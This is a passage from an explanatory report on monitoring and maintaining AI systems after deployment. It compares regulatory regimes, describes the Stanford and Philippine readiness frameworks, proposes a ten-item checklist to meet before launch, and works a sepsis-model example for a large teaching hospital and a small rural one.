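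The JPMorgan case shows that an institution with money, experts and a formal review can still approve a model that nobody has tested properly. But one famous loss can't show whether the guidance works on average. All the large American banks came under it at once, so there is no good comparison group, and cases where a validator stops a bad model don't make the news.

The OCC has since recognised the burden on smaller banks. In October 2025 it said that it did not require yearly validation from community banks, including those with up to $30 billion in assets, and that they could set the frequency according to their own risks. Many hospitals and nearly all school districts have far less money than a bank of that size.

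### The rules side by side

The rules differ most in who can force a system to stop and what happens if nobody does.

| Rule | Who is bound | What they must monitor | Who must be able to stop the system | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Performance, security and harmful effects of high-impact AI | The agency; no particular person | None beyond having to stop |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Deployers of high-risk AI | Operation, according to the provider's instructions | The deployer, through overseers with authority | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; each country decides whether to fine public bodies |
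| EU AI Act, Article 72 (same dates) | Providers of high-risk AI | Performance over the product's lifetime | The provider, by correcting, disabling or recalling it | Same maximum |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary | Quality in use | Not among the seven elements | None |
| Radiology societies' statement | Nobody; it is professional advice | Performance, or the need to assess it, at least yearly | Each institution decides | None |
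| FDA reporting rules | Manufacturers, importers and facilities using devices | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | The manufacturer, or the FDA through a recall | Legal action by the FDA |
| US bank guidance of 2011 | Banks | Whether each model works as intended | Staff who control model risk | None of its own, but supervisors can act |

Of these rules, only M-25-21 generally requires an agency to stop using a system if the maintenance work isn't done, and it leaves that decision to the agency that wants to keep the system. The European rules add large fines but do not yet apply. The bank guidance comes with regular outside inspections, while the two American inspectors general provided such inspections only for the systems they happened to examine.

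All of these rules require work, but none sets a minimum number of staff or hours for it. An agency can assign the monitoring of 90 systems to one person who already has a full-time job, and its entry in the public list will look the same as if it had hired a team.

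## What minimum should an institution meet before it deploys?

Before an institution launches an AI system, it should be able to show that it can notice a failure, stop the system and carry on without it. Current rules set no such minimum, but two published frameworks help define one. Stanford Health Care wrote the first to plan the upkeep of each system, and researchers linked to the Philippine Department of Education wrote the second to judge whether an institution is ready for a system.

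### A plan for every system

The Stanford monitoring plans that Keyes and colleagues describe specify a review date, a responsible person and a response for every measure, because monitoring there has to lead to action. The plans group the measures under system integrity (whether the software runs), performance and impact.

The hospital now applies this to ChatEHR, its software for using language models on a patient's full record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes seven automated tasks that run on it. One looks for inpatients who may suit hospice care. Clinicians' feedback on its suggestions was positive 81% of the time, and staff referred 20% of the patients they had confirmed. Another looks for infections after surgery. Stanford aims for reviewers to confirm only 10% of its flags, because the task deliberately flags many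 patients to avoid missing infections. That rate would be alarming for the hospice task, so each system needs its own threshold.

To monitor system integrity, the software logs delays, errors and the number of records it processes. The team also periodically re-extracts the data of some past test patients and compares it with the original extract. This would catch a broken data link, but probably not a fault like Mayo's, because older patients' troponin results keep their old code.

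In the conference talk *Trust but verify*, Keyes (2025) gives examples of the follow-up. If clinicians start to disagree more often with a task's recommendations, the data science team has to find out why. Doctors may be writing their notes differently, or the model's instructions may need changing. One monthly report showed that GPT-4o mini, an older model, made unsupported claims about patients much more often than the others, which led to a recommendation to replace it. The team also reruns a task's test cases whenever a vendor updates or withdraws the model behind it.

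Even Stanford's monitoring has gaps. Feedback on flagged patients can't show which patients a task missed. Some tasks have no performance figure because the hospital launched them before it collected feedback consistently. The monitoring plans also depend on a team of software engineers, product managers and data scientists inside the IT department. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the effort and cost are a challenge for health systems with fewer resources.

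### A check on the institution

*Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) assesses the institution that will use an AI system, with a separate assessment for each system. The assessment's five dimensions come from two projects in a large public school system.

| Dimension | What the institution needs | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional and operational compatibility | A route to approval, someone who can decide on launch, trained operators, and timing that fits the calendar | A working system waits for approval or misses its window |
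| Data ecosystem maturity | Representative data, and the means to collect, share, label and delete them | A promising model never reaches its target population |
| Human oversight capacity | Qualified reviewers who can override the system, and somewhere to refer people | Human review exists in name only |
| Fiscal sustainability | A budget for upkeep and retraining after the pilot | Nobody can maintain the system once project money ends |
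| Regulatory alignment readiness | A legal basis for using the data, consent, and a way to challenge results | Unresolved legal questions delay or suspend the rollout |

The first project estimates young pupils' body measurements from ordinary photographs to find children who may need a referral. One school visit supplied enough data to start building a model within two months. Collecting data from more schools took more than six months longer because the team had to negotiate access with each school and work around the school calendar. About a dozen schools have used the system. The team has chosen not to roll it out faster because the training data cover too narrow a range of pupils.

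The second project analyses recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. It replaced an idea that the team dropped because the necessary data did not exist. Internal reviewers would not let the project grow beyond a limited pilot until the team had met certain conditions. These included limits on who could see a child's risk score, a comparison with existing screening, rules against stigmatising labels, and a plan for keeping the project going when the leadership changed.

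Legara and colleagues sort gaps into those that block deployment, those that limit it to a pilot, and those that the institution can track while it deploys, rather than adding the dimensions up into a score. Doubts about whether sharing the data is legal might block a system, while a shortage of trained operators might limit it to a pilot. A team that includes frontline staff and an outside reviewer should make the assessment before the pilot and repeat it at every later stage.

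The framework explains why two projects stalled, but the researchers derived its five dimensions from those same projects, which weakens the evidence for it. Neither project shows what happens after a school system meets all five. Legara and colleagues say that independent teams would have to test the framework in other countries and sectors before anyone could recommend it for general use.

### Ten items

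Stanford's framework assumes a hospital can carry out its plans, and the Philippine framework has little on how to detect a decline after launch. The list below combines the two with lessons from earlier failures. "Data" in the last column means that measurements show the problem exists or how quickly a check can find it.

| Item | Minimum before launch | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | One named person on duty who can stop the system alone | Judgement, from cases such as New York's chatbot |
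| Inventory | Each system's version, inputs and data sources | Data on changed codes and software |
| Local baseline | Results on the institution's own cases, with a warning level and a stop level | Data for the baseline, judgement for the levels |
| Labels | Enough outcomes to detect a harmful decline within an agreed time, or a pool that has them | Data: the wait depends on the number of events |
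| Telemetry | Counts of missing and late inputs, errors and use | Data, but from few systems |
| Contract rights | Notice of changes, logs, permission to test, return of data | Judgement, from vendors' published failures |
| Fallback | Staff who have recently done the work with the system off | Judgement; studies of lost skill disagree |
| Incident route | One place to report problems, and someone who reads the reports | Judgement, from cases |
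| Funding | Money for upkeep until the planned end of use | Judgement; cost estimates are rough |
| Retirement plan | What would end the system's use, and who then handles records, data and appeals | Judgement, from cases such as Los Angeles's school chatbot |

The owner has to be one person, because several bodies that share responsibility can all discuss a fault without any of them switching the system off. Shared responsibility is already the norm. In the national survey by Chang and colleagues, a quarter of hospitals named four different bodies as accountable for evaluating predictive AI.

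An inventory that lists each model's inputs lets an institution prepare for changes it knows are coming. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) tested two commercial sepsis models on intensive-care records, using versions rebuilt from published input lists because the originals were not available. Models with the inputs of Epic's product lost 0.08 to 0.20 of AUROC over time, while models with a rival's more stable inputs lost 0.02 to 0.05. A major cause was the 2015 switch to a new set of diagnosis codes, and retraining without those codes reduced the loss by 0.15. Hospitals knew about the switch in advance, so a hospital with a list of the models that used diagnosis codes could have acted before it happened.

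Version numbers are harder to get. The University of California, San Francisco monitors AI scribes, which draft clinical notes, partly because vendors often update them without notice. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) reports that after one update made the drafts more concise, clinicians removed unnecessary text less often. That update seems to have been an improvement, but a later one may not be, which is a reason for contracts to require vendors to give notice of updates.

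A baseline has to come from the institution's own patients because results elsewhere may not carry over. *Validation of a prediction model for postpartum hospital use in geographic contexts* found that a model predicting hospital use after childbirth was slightly less accurate at ranking rural patients by risk than other patients. For a sepsis model, the baseline should also record how early each alert arrives, as *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) recommends for models that predict an event. An alert may count as correct but be useless if it arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics.

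Each warning and stop level needs a set response. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that crossing a level lead to an investigation, a supervised update or, if patients are at risk, suspension. The DiMe Society, which works on digital medicine, puts the steps in this order: pause, recalibrate, retire. Where to set the levels is still a judgement about how many missed cases are tolerable.

### Less for a minor tool

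The ten items would be excessive for software that tidies up meeting notes. How much of each an institution needs depends on how much harm a wrong output can do before someone corrects it.

| Use | What the institution needs |
|---|---|
| A person can easily spot and undo a mistake, as with meeting notes | An owner, an entry in the inventory, an off switch and somewhere to complain |
| A professional checks every output, as with drafted letters to patients | Also a baseline, telemetry, contract rights and regular review of a sample |
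| The output triggers or delays treatment, money or an investigation | All ten, with a rehearsed fallback and a detection time agreed in advance |

A tool in the middle row can end up in the bottom row if reviewers have too little time. A clinician who has 20 seconds for each letter can't check it properly, so the institution should treat the tool as if nobody checked its letters.

Institutions with many language model tools may be able to share some of the monitoring work across those tools. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring a capability, such as summarising, across every tool that relies on it, instead of monitoring each task separately. According to the journal version, the riskiest tools will still need individual monitoring, but they will probably be a minority.

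### Two hospitals, one sepsis model

Suppose two American hospitals want the same sepsis model from the company that supplies their electronic records. One is a teaching hospital with 400 beds and 20,000 admissions a year, and the other is a rural hospital with 25 beds and 1,000 admissions a year. In *Early prediction of onset of sepsis in Clinical Setting* (2024), 6% of 50,014 hospital encounters involved sepsis. At that rate, the teaching hospital would have 100 cases a month and the rural hospital would have five.

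The entries on baseline, labels and cost follow from the hospitals' sizes. The others are plausible assumptions.

| Item | 400-bed teaching hospital | 25-bed rural hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Fails: four committees share responsibility and none can act at night | Passes: the nurse in charge can switch the alerts off |
| Inventory | Passes | Passes: it has only a few systems to list |
| Local baseline | Passes after a silent run of three months | Fails: a full year gives only a rough figure |
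| Labels | Passes | Fails alone |
| Telemetry | Passes | Partly: the vendor reports outages but not missing inputs |
| Contract rights | Passes: it negotiated notice and logs | Fails: it has the vendor's standard terms |
| Fallback | Fails: wards dropped their old sepsis checks two years ago | Passes: nurses still do them |
| Incident route | Passes | Passes |
| Funding | Passes: about $1.35 per admission | Fails: about $27 per admission, with a grant for one year |
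| Retirement plan | Passes | Fails, but could copy another hospital's |

The baseline fails at the rural hospital because there are too few cases, although labelling them would take little time, since a nurse could review five charts in an afternoon. If the model catches 80% of cases, the 95% margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points after three months at the teaching hospital (300 cases) and about 10 points after a year at the rural one (60 cases). The rural hospital could not tell a model that catches 70% from one that catches 90%. The cumulative-sum test would take about 20 months to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% at the rural hospital, compared with one month at the teaching hospital. It would take about three months to detect a fall to 30% at the rural hospital.

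The costs assume $27,000 a year per model, the earlier estimate for a hospital with ten models. A hospital with one would probably pay more per model, because it could not spread the cost of the monitoring software. *Payer mix shifts and profitability at critical access hospitals, 2011 to 2023* describes narrow and declining margins at America's small critical access hospitals, which number more than 1,300.

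The teaching hospital fails only two items, but both should block a live launch of a sepsis model. If the alerts went wrong on a Saturday night, nobody could stop them, and staff would have no routine to return to. The hospital can run the model without showing staff its alerts while it appoints an owner and retrains ward staff, then start live use on one ward. Both fixes might take a few weeks.

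The rural hospital fails more items but could still make some use of the model. It could show the alerts on one ward for six months, provided a low score never cancels or delays a nurse's usual check. It would first have to close the gap in telemetry, for instance by having a nurse compare the inputs behind ten scores with the patients' charts each week. The model in the 2024 sepsis study flagged 8.1% of encounters, and 61% of those alerts were correct. If the hospital's model did as well, 1,000 admissions a year would produce about seven alerts a month, four of them correct, and one nurse could review them all. It may do worse, because the model in the study was less accurate when a patient's record covered only a few hours, and rural hospitals often transfer their sickest patients quickly.

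The rural hospital should not use the score to decide who can skip a check, or extend the score to every ward, until it has joined a pool and found money for the following years.

### Why make it a condition

The main argument for a precondition is that an institution that can't monitor and maintain an AI system can't learn from a bad launch. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a computer scientist recalls a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months. The problem was discovered only because a researcher thought the data made no sense. The study also suggests that hospitals have an incentive not to look for failures, since the law does not always hold them liable for harms they say they never knew about. Requiring hospitals to show, before they launch a system, that they can detect its failures would remove that incentive.

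The timing of a readiness check also matters. Legara and colleagues observe that gaps in readiness often surface only after a pilot has started, when the institution has committed money and would find it politically difficult to reverse. A check before launch can also expose faults unrelated to upkeep, as it might have done with Michigan's fraud system. The review *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* likewise advises health systems to assess whether they have the staff for validation, monitoring and recalibration.

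### Poorer institutions and pooled monitoring

A precondition would be hardest on the institutions with the fewest alternatives. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* notes that rural patients have worse outcomes after trauma and stroke, and that their hospitals often lack the specialists to treat them. It found few AI tools aimed at these emergencies. Small rural hospitals already use less AI than other hospitals, and ten more requirements could widen that gap. In a survey by Chang and colleagues, 50% of critical access hospitals (the official category for remote hospitals with about 25 beds or fewer) used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 80% of other hospitals.

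Hospitals of this size could address the problem by pooling their monitoring. Twenty of them would together have as many sepsis cases as the teaching hospital, and could detect a shared decline as quickly. They may not have to exchange patient records. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* presents a service for monitoring AI across sites, and *Large language models require a new form of oversight* argues that organisations could monitor language models together without sharing data or models.

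Pooled monitoring is still mostly a design, and rural hospitals can't yet join it as a service. The FAMOS team has tested its system only in simulation, and joint monitoring of language models would require every member to log its use of them in the same way. The pool also needs funding, and it will miss a fault that affects only one member. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reported in 2024 that colleagues were adapting Stanford's methods for hospitals with lower technology budgets. That would help those hospitals with planning but would not increase their number of cases.

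Understaffed hospitals may also need to meet a stricter minimum, because the shortage that makes them want a tool can also make its mistakes harder to catch. Brady and colleagues warn that automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's decision over a person's, may be stronger where there are too few radiologists to supervise the output.

### When waiting does harm

Delaying deployment also harms patients if existing care is worse than the tool. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a report from the American think tank Paragon Health Institute, warns that misguided regulation could delay lifesaving innovations, though it favours low-cost surveillance after launch.

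Suppose nurses at the rural hospital now recognise 36 of its 60 yearly sepsis cases in time, and would recognise 45 with the model's help. If the hospital waited a year for a monitoring partner, nine more patients would miss a timely diagnosis. If it launched at once and the model later lost half its benefit, the nurses would still catch 40 or 41 cases a year, which is more than they catch without the model, so a strict precondition would do harm here.

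The argument depends on the nurses continuing to check everyone. If they came to rely on the alerts alone, and the model caught only 30 cases, six fewer patients than before would get a timely diagnosis. The argument also depends on the hospital knowing that 36 patients get one now. When UCHealth, a health system in Colorado, licensed Epic's model in 2017, it already had a sepsis programme built on an older early warning score. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019) describes how it set out to compare the two. Without such a comparison, a hospital is guessing that its current practice is worse.

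The compromise is to use the system more narrowly, as in the rural hospital's single ward. This keeps part of the benefit and limits the damage. But if half the sepsis cases occur on other wards, about half of the nine patients still don't benefit. Nurses may also gradually relax their checks even though the rules forbid it. And an institution can call a system a pilot for years to avoid the full requirements, much as the US immigration agency relabelled a licence plate reader that was already in use.

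### Paperwork and approvals that expire

Any checklist can become paperwork that nobody acts on. NASA's conflicting statements under M-25-21 are one example, and a hospital could likewise name an owner who doesn't know how to turn the system off.

One remedy is to let approval lapse unless the institution renews it with fresh evidence. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* proposes "sunset" clauses that would do this. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) sets out a more formal version, in which an assessor scores a system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, control and auditability. The system has to reach the threshold on every score, so good accuracy can't make up for a missing off switch. The result is approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. An approved system gets a digital certificate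 with an expiry date, and the authority can suspend or revoke the certificate after an incident or if the model drifts.

Nobody appears to have tried this scheme, and its formula has a flaw. Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm but approves systems whose scores are high enough. Under the formula as written, a more dangerous system would pass more easily, so an assessor would have to reverse the risk score and the score for effects on third parties.

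Expiry also works poorly when there are few cases. After six months, the rural hospital would have at most 30 sepsis cases, so a measured sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 14 points. The renewal could show whether the hospital had monitored the model, but it could hardly establish that the model still worked. Renewal can also become routine paperwork, and a missed deadline could switch off a useful system.

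Demonstrations are harder to fake than documents. An inspector could ask the owner to switch the alerts off on an ordinary day, trace one patient's score back to its inputs, or show what staff did about the last warning. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* reports that the Joint Commission has a new certification that covers an organisation's ability to monitor and validate AI. The certification process could include such tests if inspectors ask for more than policies.

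### The missing trial

No published trial appears to show that patients or benefit claimants do better when institutions have to meet requirements like these. The advice goes back to at least 1975, when Shortliffe and Davis set out eight steps for introducing computer advice into medicine, the last of which was to release a system with plans for maintaining and updating it. The case for such plans still rests on failures that occurred without them, and those failures can't show how many a plan would have prevented.

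Pooling, narrower use and expiring approvals are also untested, so they do not answer this objection. A regional hospital group could test the requirements by introducing them at its hospitals in random order and comparing missed cases, false alarms and the time taken to fix faults. The trial would need many hospitals because serious failures are rare. Hospitals without monitoring would not record their own failures, so a fair comparison would need outside reviewers to look for them in the same way at every site.

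Naming an owner, listing inputs and practising with the system off take a few days of staff time, so an institution can reasonably adopt them on judgement despite the lack of a trial. A regulator needs stronger evidence to require institutions to collect enough labels or pay for a data scientist, because that could keep a small hospital from using a model at all.
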